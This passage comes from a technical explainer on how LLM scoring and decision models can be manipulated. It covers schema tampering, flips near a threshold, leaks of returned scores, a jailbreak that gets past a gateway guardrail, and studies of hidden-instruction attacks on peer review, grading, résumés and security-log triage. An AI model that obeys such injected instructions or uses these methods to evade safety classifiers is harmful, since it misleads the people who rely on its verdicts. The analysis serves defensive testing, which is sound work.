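Schema wording that steers the answer is a design fault. It becomes an attack surface when a customer, a plug-in or another component can supply or edit the schema. For example, a claims platform might let each client define its own categories, a plug-in might supply its own field descriptions, and some pipelines have a model write the questions.

Making models follow definitions more faithfully helps the insurer as long as it controls the definitions, but it also gives more power to anyone else who can edit them. If the insurer's program pays whenever the answer is `no`, an intruder who swaps the two definitions makes a faithful model answer `no` for the suspicious claims, while a model that follows names would keep giving its old answers.

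Research on AI agents has tested the risk of schemas from third parties. An agent chooses among software tools, such as one that makes bank transfers, partly by reading each tool's description. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same hostile text either in a tool's description or in the data the tool returned. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 74.6% of cases when the text was in the description and 8.8% when it was in the data. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 6.8% and 54.9%. The averages across all models were closer, at 31.5% for the description and 37.5% for the data. Because models differ this much, a company has to test the model it uses through both routes.

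Some defences also work better on one route than the other. Sakib and colleagues found that repeating the user's instruction or marking untrusted text greatly reduced attacks through returned data but left much more risk from attacks through tool descriptions. A filter that took tool descriptions into account suppressed both kinds of attack. These agents carried out multi-step tasks, so the percentages don't apply to a pipeline that returns one score. Still, the insurer would be wrong to assume that a defence tested on claim files also covers its plug-ins.

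A hostile schema can also undermine a model's safety training, as *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) demonstrates.

### Neutral names

One remedy is to name the options 0 and 1, or A and B, and put all the meaning in the definitions. The program then translates the answer back into an action. Azizi and colleagues tested this on PolicyBench, a set of synthetic support tickets in which only the definitions state the rule for escalating a ticket. Replacing meaningful names with A and B raised accuracy by 15.1 percentage points.

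The gain from neutral names depends on whether the rule is in the name or the definition. On ordinary classification tasks, a good name already gives the model most of what it needs. Deleting every definition changed one Laya model's accuracy by less than a point from about 85%, while keeping the definitions and making the names neutral lowered it to 79.7%. Sun and colleagues saw a larger loss on 683 questions with three to sixteen options, where replacing the option names with letters changed 52.4% of Laya's decisions and cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. The insurer should therefore expect more from neutral names when its definitions contain company policy than when they only explain what "plumbing" means.

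Even letters aren't neutral for every model. Open-Jev had a flip rate of 26.0% with A/B. Random strings had a lower average flip rate, 11.7%, but one pair of strings produced 31.6%.

Even with neutral names, the wording of the definitions can influence the answer. In *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark of typed decision models, rewording a rule without changing its meaning changed the strongest model's accuracy by 24 points. Every typed model that Azizi and colleagues tested, including VON, also failed to account for a reversed yes/no question. If the insurer changes "Is this claim suspicious?" to "Is this claim free of suspicion?", it can't assume that the probabilities will reverse too.

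### A name-swap test before release

A developer can check for the problem without labelled data or access to the model's parameters. Azizi and colleagues propose sending a question twice, changing only the option names, and comparing the probabilities assigned to each definition. Sun and colleagues instead swap the definitions of two names and compare the flip rate with that of neutral names. Repeating some identical requests helps with either method, because a model such as Jev can change its answer even when the request stays the same.

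The test has to use the company's own cases and names. With the names negative/positive, Laya flipped 90.3% of decisions about invoices but 13.0% of those about security alerts. Such tests are still rare. Tang and Zheng found one in only 1 of the 27 early papers on typed models where it would have applied.

Passing the release test is not evidence of accuracy. A model that always chose the definition "Nothing suspicious" would pass because its answer would never change, but it would also pay every fraudulent claim. A test that changes only the names of the options can also miss an effect of their order. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna, accessed through a beta version of OpenAI's Decisions API, always gave the same decision when they repeated an identical request. But reversing the order of the options changed 23% of its row classifications, and at least 92% of the changed decisions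 went to whichever option now came first. The release test should therefore reverse the order too.

### Change control for schemas

These results are a reason to treat a schema's field names, descriptions, options and their order like code, with a recorded version, a named reviewer for every edit and a new test run before release. Lin recommends keeping each definition in one place, wherever the model in use follows it most reliably, because duplicate copies can come to contradict each other.

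Edits that look harmless also need testing, such as adding a "cannot determine" option so that a model can report missing evidence. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that adding an option to a Jev question shifts the odds between the existing options, even when all the names are neutral. The added option changed the top choice in only 5% to 6% of cases, unless it was a near-copy of an existing one. But because the odds shift, a threshold that the insurer tuned on the old list may no longer be right for the new one.

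TypeSafe AI's service doesn't provide this control. PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?* points out that the team using Jev has to pin the model version itself and approve any changes to the questions.

If a plug-in downloads its descriptions each time the pipeline starts, its supplier can change them after the insurer's review and bypass change control, so the insurer should store an approved copy and reject any other. A reviewer also can't tell how far a definition will move the scores just by reading it, and an insider with the right to approve edits can approve a harmful one. Where clients must write their own categories, the platform can at least apply each client's schema only to that client's cases.

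## How a small shift in a score changes a decision

Under its rule, the insurer pays a claim with a `fraud_risk` of 29 but sends one with a score of 34 to a human handler. Lowering a claim's score from 34 to 29 therefore changes the decision, even though the claim is no less fraudulent. An attacker's gain from moving scores depends on how far they can move them and how many claims score just above the threshold.

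### Threshold, margin and flip

Let $t$ be the threshold, which is 30 in the insurer's rule, and let $s$ be a claim's score without the attacker's text. The rule pays if $s < t$. For a claim that would go to a handler, the margin is $s - t$. If the attacker's text lowers the score by $d$, the decision flips when $s \geq t$ and $s - d < t$. Across many claims with different scores $S$, the share that the rule newly approves is

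$$P(t \leq S < t + d)$$

A 5-point shift changes the decision for claims that score 30 to 34. A claim that scores 90 stays with the handler even if the text lowers its score by 55 points.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a flip in working software. Agentgateway is an open-source program that sits between users and a language model. Its Jev guardrail rates each request from 0 to 3 for signs of a jailbreak (an attempt to make a model drop its safety rules) and rejects any request that scores 2 or more. A well-known jailbreak scored 2.5. After the researchers inserted an argument into it, the average score fell to 1.8, and the gateway forwarded the request in all three trials. The drop of 0.7 was enough because the original score was only 0.5 above the cutoff. The server behind the gateway gave a fixed reply, so the test doesn't show whether a real model would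 have complied.

The same text doesn't move every score equally. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) studied models that read images and text, and found that irrelevant text changed a margin $m_0$ to roughly $a m_0 + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This moves the decision threshold for the original margin from 0 to $-b/a$. For example, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.4$, every "yes" with an original margin below 0.5 becomes a "no". Decisions flipped most often in cases that started near the threshold, and Wu and Lim also link successful attacks on Jev to small initial margins.

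### What a five-point shift costs

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, all small enough to meet the rule's other condition, and 1.2% of them receive each score near 30. Then 6% of the claims, or 600, score from 30 to 34. If every claimant adds text that lowers the score by 5 points, the insurer makes 600 extra automatic payments. If a tenth of the claimants do so, and their scores are distributed like everyone else's, it makes 60 extra payments, which cost $120,000 at $2,000 each.

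The $120,000 is the amount paid without review, and the loss is smaller if a handler would have approved some of the claims anyway. The assumption about who attacks matters more. Of the 1,000 attackers in this example, 940 gain nothing, because their scores were already below 30 or were too high for 5 points to help. If claimants could see their scores before adding text, only the 60 who could benefit would need to attack, and the insurer would still lose $120,000. But if most fraudulent claims score above 60, a 5-point shift gains the fraudsters almost nothing.

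The average shift in score isn't enough to calculate the loss. Text that lowers every score by 5 points has the same average effect as text that lowers one score in ten by 50. The first adds 600 payments. If 4,000 claims score between 30 and 79, the second adds about 400, including some for claims the model rated very suspicious. A test should therefore report how many decisions changed as well as the average change in score.

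The insurer could also lower its threshold to a score where fewer claims fall. If only 0.4% of claims fell at each score near 20, a threshold of 20 would cut the 600 extra payments to 200. But handlers would have to review every claim that scores from 20 to 29, including the honest ones.

### Other ways to turn a score into an action

Rounding scores to a coarser scale can hide small changes, but whether this makes the decision safer depends on where the rounding happens. If the insurer's program groups scores from 0 to 100 into ten bands and pays claims in the lowest three, nothing changes, because the boundary is still at 30. If the model scores claims on a scale of 1 to 10, text that would have moved the finer score by 5 points may have no effect, or it may move the score by a whole level. If 12% of claims are on the level just above the threshold, moving all of them down one level would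 add 1,200 payments. Moving half of them would add 600, the same as before.

When a model returns a probability for each level, the program can use either the most probable level or the probability-weighted average, which is what Jev's Score questions return. Suppose the model rates how well the evidence supports an insurance claim, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (conclusively), and the insurer pays claims that score 2 or above.

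| Probabilities of levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Most probable level | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Same claim after 0.20 moves from level 0 to level 4 | 0 | 2.05 |
| 0.42, 0.18, 0, 0, 0.40 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Same claim after 0.03 moves from level 0 to level 4 | 4 | 1.90 |

In the first claim, moving 0.20 of the probability up four levels adds 0.8 to the weighted score. This triggers a payment under the weighted rule, although level 0 is still the most probable. In the second claim, moving 0.03 of the probability changes the most probable level from 0 to 4 but leaves the weighted score below 2. An attacker can exploit the weighted score by adding a little probability at the far end of the scale, and can exploit the most probable level when the two leading levels are nearly tied.

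Research on using language models as judges tends to favour the weighted score. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that taking the most probable level discards information, because very different distributions can have the same top level. This is a good reason to use the weighted score when no one has tampered with the inputs, but it doesn't make the score harder to manipulate. The weighted score and the most probable level often agree when the model reasons before it answers, since *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning often concentrates the probability on fewer levels.

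When a model picks from options such as teams or actions, the margin is the gap between the probabilities of the top two options. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that the model's choice can change only if the change in the top option's score plus the largest change in any other option's score is at least as large as the margin. The proof concerns image classifiers but uses only arithmetic on the scores, so it applies here too. If two teams have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, moving slightly more than 0.02 from the first to the second changes the choice. If one team has 0.97, an attacker has to move at least 0.47.

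Some rules have no threshold. The insurer might pay an immediate advance that shrinks as the risk grows, so that a claim with a `fraud_risk` of 40 gets 60% of its value. On a $2,000 claim, a 5-point shift is worth $100. If a tenth of the 10,000 claimants attack, the insurer pays out an extra $100,000, close to the $120,000 under the hard threshold. But the money goes to all 1,000 attackers, except those whose scores are already below 5, rather than to the 60 who gain under the hard threshold. No single payment looks odd, and even an attacker who knows nothing about his score gains something. Paying out `estimated_loss` is riskier, because text that raises the estimate from 3,400 to 4,400 earns the attacker $1,000.

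### Why averaging doesn't remove a shift

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that single verdicts from language-model judges had an average flip rate of 13.6% when requests were repeated at a common randomness setting. Combining several runs reduced this noise, but the least stable 28% of questions needed 15 or more runs. An insurer might hope that averaging would also protect it from attackers.

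Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove the shift in the score, because every run reads the attacker's text. Suppose run $r$ returns $s - d + \varepsilon_r$, where $s$ is the expected score without the attack, $d$ is the shift the attack causes, and $\varepsilon_r$ is independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, but its mean is still $s - d$.

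Suppose a claim has a true average score of 33, the noise is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the attacker's text lowers the average to 28. With one run, the insurer pays the claim 23% of the time without the attack and 69% of the time with it. If the insurer averages 16 runs, these figures become 0.1% and 98%, so averaging almost eliminates accidental payments but also makes the attack nearly certain to work.

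Averaging helps when the text moves a score toward the threshold but not across it. If the text lowers another claim's score from 37 to 32, the insurer pays that claim 31% of the time when it uses one run, but only 2% of the time when it averages 16 runs. Averaging is therefore worth doing to reduce random variation, but the insurer needs another defense against text that moves the average across the threshold.

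### What returned scores reveal

An attacker who sees the score can tell whether a new version of his text helped, even when the decision stays the same. Hu and colleagues compared a single attempt with a full search guided by the score, using 465 pairs of a question and an attack method. The single attempt flipped 13.1% of Jev's decisions, and the search flipped 43.2%. For attacks that added arguments or commands, successful searches took a median of 24 queries. The search also had more attempts and could choose the best of them, so the scores don't account for the whole difference.

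A large change in probability can leave the decision unchanged. Wu and Lim let an attacker use Jev's scores to improve injected instructions. The average of the highest probabilities the attacker reached for the target action nearly doubled, from 0.043 to 0.084, and most of that gain came within about eight queries. But the share of cases in which Jev reliably chose the target action rose only from 1.8% to 3.5%, because most cases started too far from the decision boundary.

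It is less clear how much protection an operator gains by hiding the probabilities. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's Decisions API, which returns probabilities, and through an ordinary chat interface that returned only a letter. The success rate was 88.2% through the API and 76.5% through the chat interface, where each success cost about seven times as much, partly because the attacker had to ask nine times to estimate the probabilities from the answers. But the two interfaces also differed in their prompts and in how the model produced its answer. The researchers, who work for a security vendor, did not test an attacker who saw only labels on the Decisions API, so the lower success rate can't be attributed to the missing probabilities alone.

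Rounding hides small changes in a score. If the insurer shows scores to the nearest ten, a fall from 44 to 36 is invisible because both appear as 40. Rounding to two decimal places hides very little, though. In Wu and Lim's experiment, Jev's probabilities had two decimals, and the attacker still found a visible improvement in 59.8% of cases. GPT-6 Luna also returns two decimals, yet Birur and colleagues broke it more often than Cloudflare's Clef, which returns four. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rounding, but it shows that coarser output doesn't make a model safe.

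The insurer should keep the full score internally and show outsiders only the decision. A claimant who learns only the outcome gets less explanation, but the insurer loses nothing it needs. If its own software kept only a yes or no, the insurer could no longer send the most suspicious claims to its best handlers, or work out what a different threshold would have done without scoring every claim again. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes such a verdict as a one-bit version of the probability, which produces many ties and discards most of the ranking. Hiding the score from outsiders won't stop an attacker who practises on his own account with the same model, and limits on the number of queries may not stop him either. Birur and colleagues' successful attacks took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, which a patient attacker could spread over a day.

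### How much of a change is noise

Some decisions would change even without an attack. A tester measures this noise floor by resending identical requests and counting the decisions that change. If 9% of decisions change with the attacker's text and 3% change on repetition, the attack accounts for roughly 6 percentage points.

Jev's published noise floors are low but vary between studies. Hu and colleagues found errors in 4 of 2,388 repeated calls (0.17%) on questions that Jev had already answered correctly twice. Wang and colleagues measured 1.4% on their questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that 2.9% to 3.3% of verdicts on one set of grading tasks changed at least once in five passes. All of those changes occurred in cases where the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. These rates are higher partly because each case had several chances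 to change.

Other models can be far noisier. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10% on the same infrastructure, roughly forty times the rate. A company therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured on one model applies to another, even one from the same supplier.

The comparison also has to account for the number of attempts. Suppose a borderline claim has a 3% chance of flipping each time the model scores it. An attacker who tries 64 useless texts and stops at the first flip will appear to succeed 86% of the time, since $1 - 0.97^{64} = 0.86$. Retesting the winning text with fresh calls guards against this. When Wang and colleagues retested their 75 successful attacks on Jev five times each, 72 worked every time, so luck explains very few of them.

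### Flips that only just cross the line

Wang and colleagues count all flips and, separately, margin flips, in which the answer ends up past the boundary by at least a tenth of the scale. On a rating from 0 to 4 where the correct level is 1, any score above 1.5 is wrong, but a margin flip needs at least 1.9. Overall, their attack caused a flip in 44.9% of Jev's correct decisions and a margin flip in 34.7%. On the five-level ratings, the figures were 43.1% and 19.0%, so more than half of those flips passed the boundary by less than a tenth of the scale. Hu and colleagues similarly continued their search until the answer was wrong by 0.1, so that it wouldn't stop at a borderline result.

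Margin flips are better evidence that the text, not chance, changed the decision. But they don't measure harm, because the insurer loses the same $2,000 whether the attacker lowers the score to 29 or to 5. Reporting only margin flips would understate the loss under a hard threshold, so a tester should also report the total number of flips.

### Whether the changed answer is wrong

A changed decision can be correct. If the customer with the burst pipe adds a genuine photograph of the damage and `fraud_risk` falls from 61 to 22, the model has responded correctly to new evidence. A study that counts every changed decision as a successful attack will count correct changes like this one too.

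JevAdvBench uses twelve kinds of attack, from misspellings to injected commands, to turn 862 questions into 7,802 attacked versions. Because some attacks can change the correct answer, language models checked each version, except reorderings, to see whether the original answer was still correct. This review left 5,586 versions.

The attacks' overall success rate depends on how the study treats the discarded versions. Before the review, the attacks flipped 55.1% of Jev's correct decisions. That figure falls to 46.3% if the discarded versions are excluded, and to 32.3% if they are counted as failed attacks. The review had the largest effect on attacks that added a new option close to the correct one. Their success rate fell from 38.4% to 8.3% because many of the new options were also correct answers.

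The 46.3% is a rough figure because the review was imperfect and most of the reference answers came from Jev itself. When another language model labelled 52 of the versions, its labels matched the first stage of the review 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.14 for that stage and about 0.4 for the stricter later stages. Three language-model agents checked the reference answers and agreed with nearly all of them. These problems are far too small to explain the gap between 46.3% and the 0.17% noise floor.

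The 46.3% is also an average over twelve methods, whose rates ranged from 2.4% for reordering the options to 92.0% for one kind of injected command. An attacker can pick whichever method works. On 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly, at least one of the methods flipped the decision.

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,093 altered inputs, with changes such as misspellings, synonyms, rewritten sentences and modified sensor readings. They checked these differently, by having two outside language models answer each altered question without seeing the reference answer. An attack passed only if both models still gave that answer. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions that at least one attack flipped.

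| Model | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7 | 36.6 |
| KEV | 49.1 | 20.0 |
| AutoTrust | 48.8 | 12.5 |
| OpenJEV | 45.4 | 12.8 |
| Bosun | 38.9 | 22.5 |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9 | 19.5 |

The check removed between two-fifths and three-quarters of the apparent success. The effect was largest on tasks where small details determine the answer. In one such task, Jev had to pick the relevant passage, and success fell from 98.0% to 20.4%. The table isn't a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers developed the attacks against Jev and reused them on the other five.

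The check can also discard a real attack if a misspelling makes both outside models err but wouldn't mislead a person. The true rate probably lies between the two columns, and people would have to read a sample of the discarded cases to narrow that range.

Even a checked result needs to be compared with the errors that occur without an attack. On 30 questions about security incidents, Jev gave a wrong answer to three when Lan and colleagues repeated the unchanged request eight times. The attacks that passed the check also flipped the answers to three questions, so on this set they did no better than repeating the request.

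## Instructions hidden in the text being scored

When an insurer's model scores a claim, much of the text it reads comes from the claimant, who wants a favorable score. Student essays, résumés and research papers also come from people with a stake in the result. Any of them can attempt prompt injection by adding a line that tells the model what score to give. The model receives that line and the genuine evidence as one stream of tokens, and only the wording and any labels around the text indicate which parts are instructions.

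An attacker targeting a scoring model only has to change a number the model would return anyway, whereas one who wants an AI agent to make a bank transfer has to get it to do something its user never asked for. Every value on the scale is a normal answer, and any score on the right side of the threshold is enough for the attacker.

Most injected text falls into a few classes. A direct override tells the model to drop its earlier instructions. A false claim of authority attributes the desired verdict to someone entitled to give it, such as an administrator. Structural imitation copies the format of the pipeline's own messages, so the attacker's text looks like the end of the data or an existing verdict. Obfuscation disguises an instruction as code, symbols or misspelled words. White letters or a tiny font can hide any of these from a human reader.

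### Peer review

Most scientific venues forbid reviewers from handing their work to a language model, but some reviewers do it anyway. In 2025, reports emerged that authors were hiding instructions in their papers to get more favourable reviews from such models. Some commentators justified this as self-defence against careless reviewers. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested whether such instructions work.

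Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Each model returned a JSON object with an overall rating. The prompt allowed only ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as acceptance. The injection was a short, plain text placed before the paper that either praised it and requested high scores or criticized it and requested low ones. The table shows the percentage of papers each model accepted and how often it gave a rating that wasn't allowed.

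| Model | No injection | Favourable injection | Hostile injection | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 | 56 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 | 56 |
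| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 70 |

Of the human reviewers' ratings for the same papers, 43% were 6 or above. GPT-5-mini came closest to that share without an injection, but the injected text controlled its verdict almost completely. Several other models, including Mistral Medium, accepted nearly everything without an injection, so the favourable injection could change little. The hostile injection is a better test of these models, and it reduced the acceptance rates of five of the ten models to zero.

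The acceptance rates of Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, but this is weak evidence that the models resisted the injections. More than half of their ratings were values that don't exist on the scale, most often 4. Keuper's schema required only that the rating be a whole number, and the allowed values were listed only in the prompt, so a 4 satisfied the schema. But a 4 could never count as an acceptance, so an injection that raised a paper's rating from 3 to 4 would not have changed the acceptance rate. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate for that reason.

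Hidden text works only if it survives the conversion from PDF to plain text. Keuper found that white and tiny text survived in ChatGPT, the PyMuPDF library and Mistral's converter when the converter read the PDF directly. The text did not survive in Google's Gemini web service, or in Mistral's converter when it worked from an image of the page. Working from an image doesn't remove instructions written in ordinary black letters, and a reviewer who never opens the paper won't see them.

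Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tried 15 kinds of injected text on 13 models. They put the text in tiny white letters at the bottom of the last page. The models scored each document on seven criteria from 0 to 5, and a total above 20 out of 35 meant acceptance. Eight open models reviewed 200 documents, some of them blank conference templates, and five commercial models reviewed 50.

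The strongest attack raised Mistral-Small's average total by 13.95 points, and attacks flipped up to 86% of the open models' decisions. Qwen3 30B resisted most of the attacks, but one still raised its acceptance rate by 37.5 percentage points. The commercial models were much steadier. None of the 15 attacks changed GPT-5's acceptance rate, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by at most 2 points, or one document in 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by up to 13 points. Some attacks backfired. Falcon3 lowered its average score by about 4 points when the injected text claimed that others had already endorsed the paper.

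The two studies got different results for GPT-5-mini. In Keuper's test, a short text raised its acceptance rate from 54% to 100%, while none of the attacks by Sahoo and colleagues raised it. Keuper placed the text before the paper, whereas Sahoo and colleagues placed theirs after it. They also used a prompt that asked the model to justify each of its seven scores and was meant to correct for bias, and 15 of their 50 documents were blank templates. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But a company can't conclude from one favourable test that a model will resist injection in its own pipeline.

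### Exams, code and résumés

Estonia plans to move its basic-school leaving exams to computers in 2027, which would make automated grading easier. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) used GPT and Gemini models to score trial essays by 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade students. The rubric had nine criteria worth up to 3 points each. The automated scores tended to fall within the range of the human graders' scores, so a model could plausibly replace one of the graders.

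The current upper-secondary exam has a safeguard that would catch some injections. Two people grade each essay, the student receives the mean of their scores, and a third person grades it if the two scores differ by more than 30%. Suppose a model replaced one of the first two graders and normally agreed with the human, and that the 30% refers to the maximum of 60 points. A hidden instruction could then raise the model's score by 18 points without triggering a third reading, and the student would gain 9. A larger increase would bring in the third grader, but it wouldn't necessarily look like cheating, since the first two graders disagreed enough to need a third on 8.5% of the 7,672 essays in 2024.

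Computer programs offer more places to hide text. A compiler ignores comments and treats variable names as arbitrary labels, but a language model reads both. In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used this difference to attack nine models that graded student programs in Python, C, C++ and Java. Their changes left each program's behaviour intact, so any rise in the grade came from the added text. They evaluated 2,500 submissions and counted an attack as successful if the grade rose by more than 15% of the total marks.

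One attack told the model to play a role other than grader, and it succeeded in more than 95% of cases with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5's failure rate reached 91% on C++ and 62% on Python. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this gap to the wordier syntax of C++, which they think hides the injected text better. Largely the same group got a very different result with GPT-5 in peer review. The stricter definition of success there doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5's average review score also hardly rose under most of the attacks. A 15% gain on that scale would have been more than 5 points.

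Real job applicants use hidden instructions too. Akdemir and Levy found résumés at the job site Indeed with instructions in small white type for any AI reader to recommend the candidate (*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*). Their pipeline compares a résumé with each of an employer's criteria and returns a label from 0 to 4, where 0 means no evidence for that criterion. A schema guarantees the format of the answer.

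The study tested ten injected texts, including overrides, false authority and emotional appeals, on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompt and defence. The data contained 1,564 pairs of a job and a job-seeker, with 16,110 criteria in total. An injection counted as successful if it significantly lowered the share of zeros, which was about a third before the attack. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted all ten texts without any added defence. GPT-4.1-mini resisted them all only with a defence written for this task and explicit warnings in the prompt.

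Akdemir and Levy's result is encouraging for Indeed, but it has two limits. Counting zeros shows whether the model invents evidence where the résumé has none, but not whether a candidate with some relevant experience rises from 2 to 4, which might matter more in a ranking. The ten texts were also fixed in advance, and no attacker revised them after seeing which failed.

### When the verdict has to come from a fixed list

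Companies also use language models to sort security logs, which record traffic to their computers. An attacker can put instructions in these logs without submitting a document, because the logs automatically store text he sends, such as a web address or an attempted username. The same request can contain both an attack on the company's database and an instruction to label the attack harmless.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 120 synthetic records of malicious traffic in each condition. One setup put the raw record in the prompt with no defence. Another used tags to mark each field as untrusted data. A further setup kept these tags and restricted the answer to "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", so no injected free text could reach the next program. The table shows the percentage of malicious records that the model labelled benign.

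| Injected text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False authority | 68 | 15 | 33 |
| Structural imitation | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Obfuscation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the fixed list in place, a false claim of authority still got a third of the malicious records labeled benign, about twice the rate when the fields were marked but the answer was free. Sampling error alone doesn't readily explain this gap of 18 percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the answer to a binary choice tipped more verdicts toward benign, but the list they describe has three labels. Another possibility is that some free answers were too hedged to count as benign, and the list forced a definite label. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

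The fixed list did help with other tasks. When the model wrote a summary of each record, structural imitation succeeded in 96% of cases without a defence and in 38% when the summary had to follow a template. Without a defence, the successful attacks rarely produced an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that checked only for that label would have missed nearly all of them. Most of the affected summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. When the model recommended a response, false authority still produced advice to take no action in 20% of cases under the fixed format, down from 34%.

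The results show that the list protects any program that reads the answer but doesn't protect the verdict. They come from one small model and artificial logs, so they don't predict the rate in a real security team.

### Single scores and comparisons

A pipeline can also have the model compare two texts instead of scoring each one. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that this made early models much harder to manipulate. They used FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters, to search for phrases that would improve the rating of any text. A four-word phrase raised the average score for summaries' overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. When the model compared summaries in pairs, the best phrase they found raised the average probability of winning only from 50.0% to 51.3%. For other qualities and for dialogue, the phrases found for comparisons raised that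 probability by between 4 and 7 percentage points.

The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the effect on rankings supports the same conclusion. When summaries were scored individually, four added words put nearly any of them in first place. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can inflate a single score just by pushing the model into a region where it gives high scores for no good reason. In a comparison, the phrase has to work whatever the other text contains.

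Pairwise comparisons look less safe in later tests with more varied attacks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks on models that judge other models' answers. The strongest was a fixed template that combined several simple kinds of injection. On translations, it succeeded in 94.55% of tests where the judge scored a single answer and 51.06% of tests where it compared two. It beat the attacks that searched for effective wording within a limited budget, so a more complicated attack isn't always stronger.

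The gap between 94.55% and 51.06% overstates the advantage of pairwise comparison, because the two tests define success differently. With single scores, an attack succeeds if the score rises by more than the text's measured quality does, or if the score stays the same while the injected text lowers that quality. With pairs, an attack succeeds only if the model fails to choose a good reference answer over a deliberately bad one, which is a much larger error. The pairwise rate also includes mistakes that the model would have made without an attack. In a smaller test with one model, attacks succeeded less often when the judge had to pick the best of three or more answers instead of two.

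Comparison would suit a conference that accepts a fixed number of papers, because it already has to rank them. It would suit the insurer less well, because knowing that one claim looks less suspicious than another doesn't establish whether either is safe to pay. The insurer could instead send the most suspicious fifth of claims to handlers. Injected text would then change which claims handlers review but not how many, so if fraudsters avoided review, handlers would review more honest customers' claims. Comparing each of 10,000 claims with every other in both orders would also take nearly 100 million requests, while scoring them individually would take 10,000, so the insurer would have to compare each claim with a small sample.

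### Decision Hijacking

Wu and Lim's result with Jev contrasts with these high success rates. They adapted InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents that use software tools, by combining 30 attacker goals with 17 user requests to make 510 cases. In each case, Jev received the user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest tool result, which contained the attacker's text. It then chose between finishing the task, calling the user's tool again and calling the tool the attacker wanted.

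Jev chose the attacker's tool in 9 of the 510 cases, or 1.8%. Adding a phrase that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions reduced this to zero, although the same phrase had made attacks stronger against some text-writing agents. In a repeated test, the plain attack raised the average probability of the attacker's tool by 0.043, and adding an override phrase lowered it by 0.032, removing most of the attack's effect.

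An attacker who could see Jev's probabilities and try up to 24 variations of his text succeeded in 18 cases, or 3.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0 to 10%, because the cases share a small number of goals and requests. Fourteen of the 18 successes pursued the same goal, dispatching an emergency service. Only one of the 18 produced a wrong choice with a confidence of 0.7 or more, so software that sent every answer below that confidence to a person would have stopped the other 17.

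Wu and Lim grouped the cases by Jev's initial margin in favor of the safe action and by how much of the tool's result the attacker had written. They call the margin small if the safe action was ahead by at most 0.1, or behind.

| | Attacker's text inside a longer result | Result consists mostly of attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 succeeded |
| Larger margin | 1 of 468 succeeded | 4 of 29 succeeded |

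The top row is less informative than it looks because the margin was measured with the attacker's first text already in place, and nine of the 18 successes had worked before he tried any variations. For those nine, a small or negative margin mostly just shows that the attack worked. The bottom row is more useful, though it contains only five successes. In the four successful cases on the right, the attacker had written between 85% and 91% of the characters in the tool's result.

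At the insurer, a contractor's comment in a long claim file resembles the 468 cases in which the attack almost never worked. A file containing little besides the claimant's own description is closer to the other group. But Wu and Lim looked for these patterns after the experiment, so the patterns are a reason to test both kinds of file and can't establish which is safe.

### Output type, training or task

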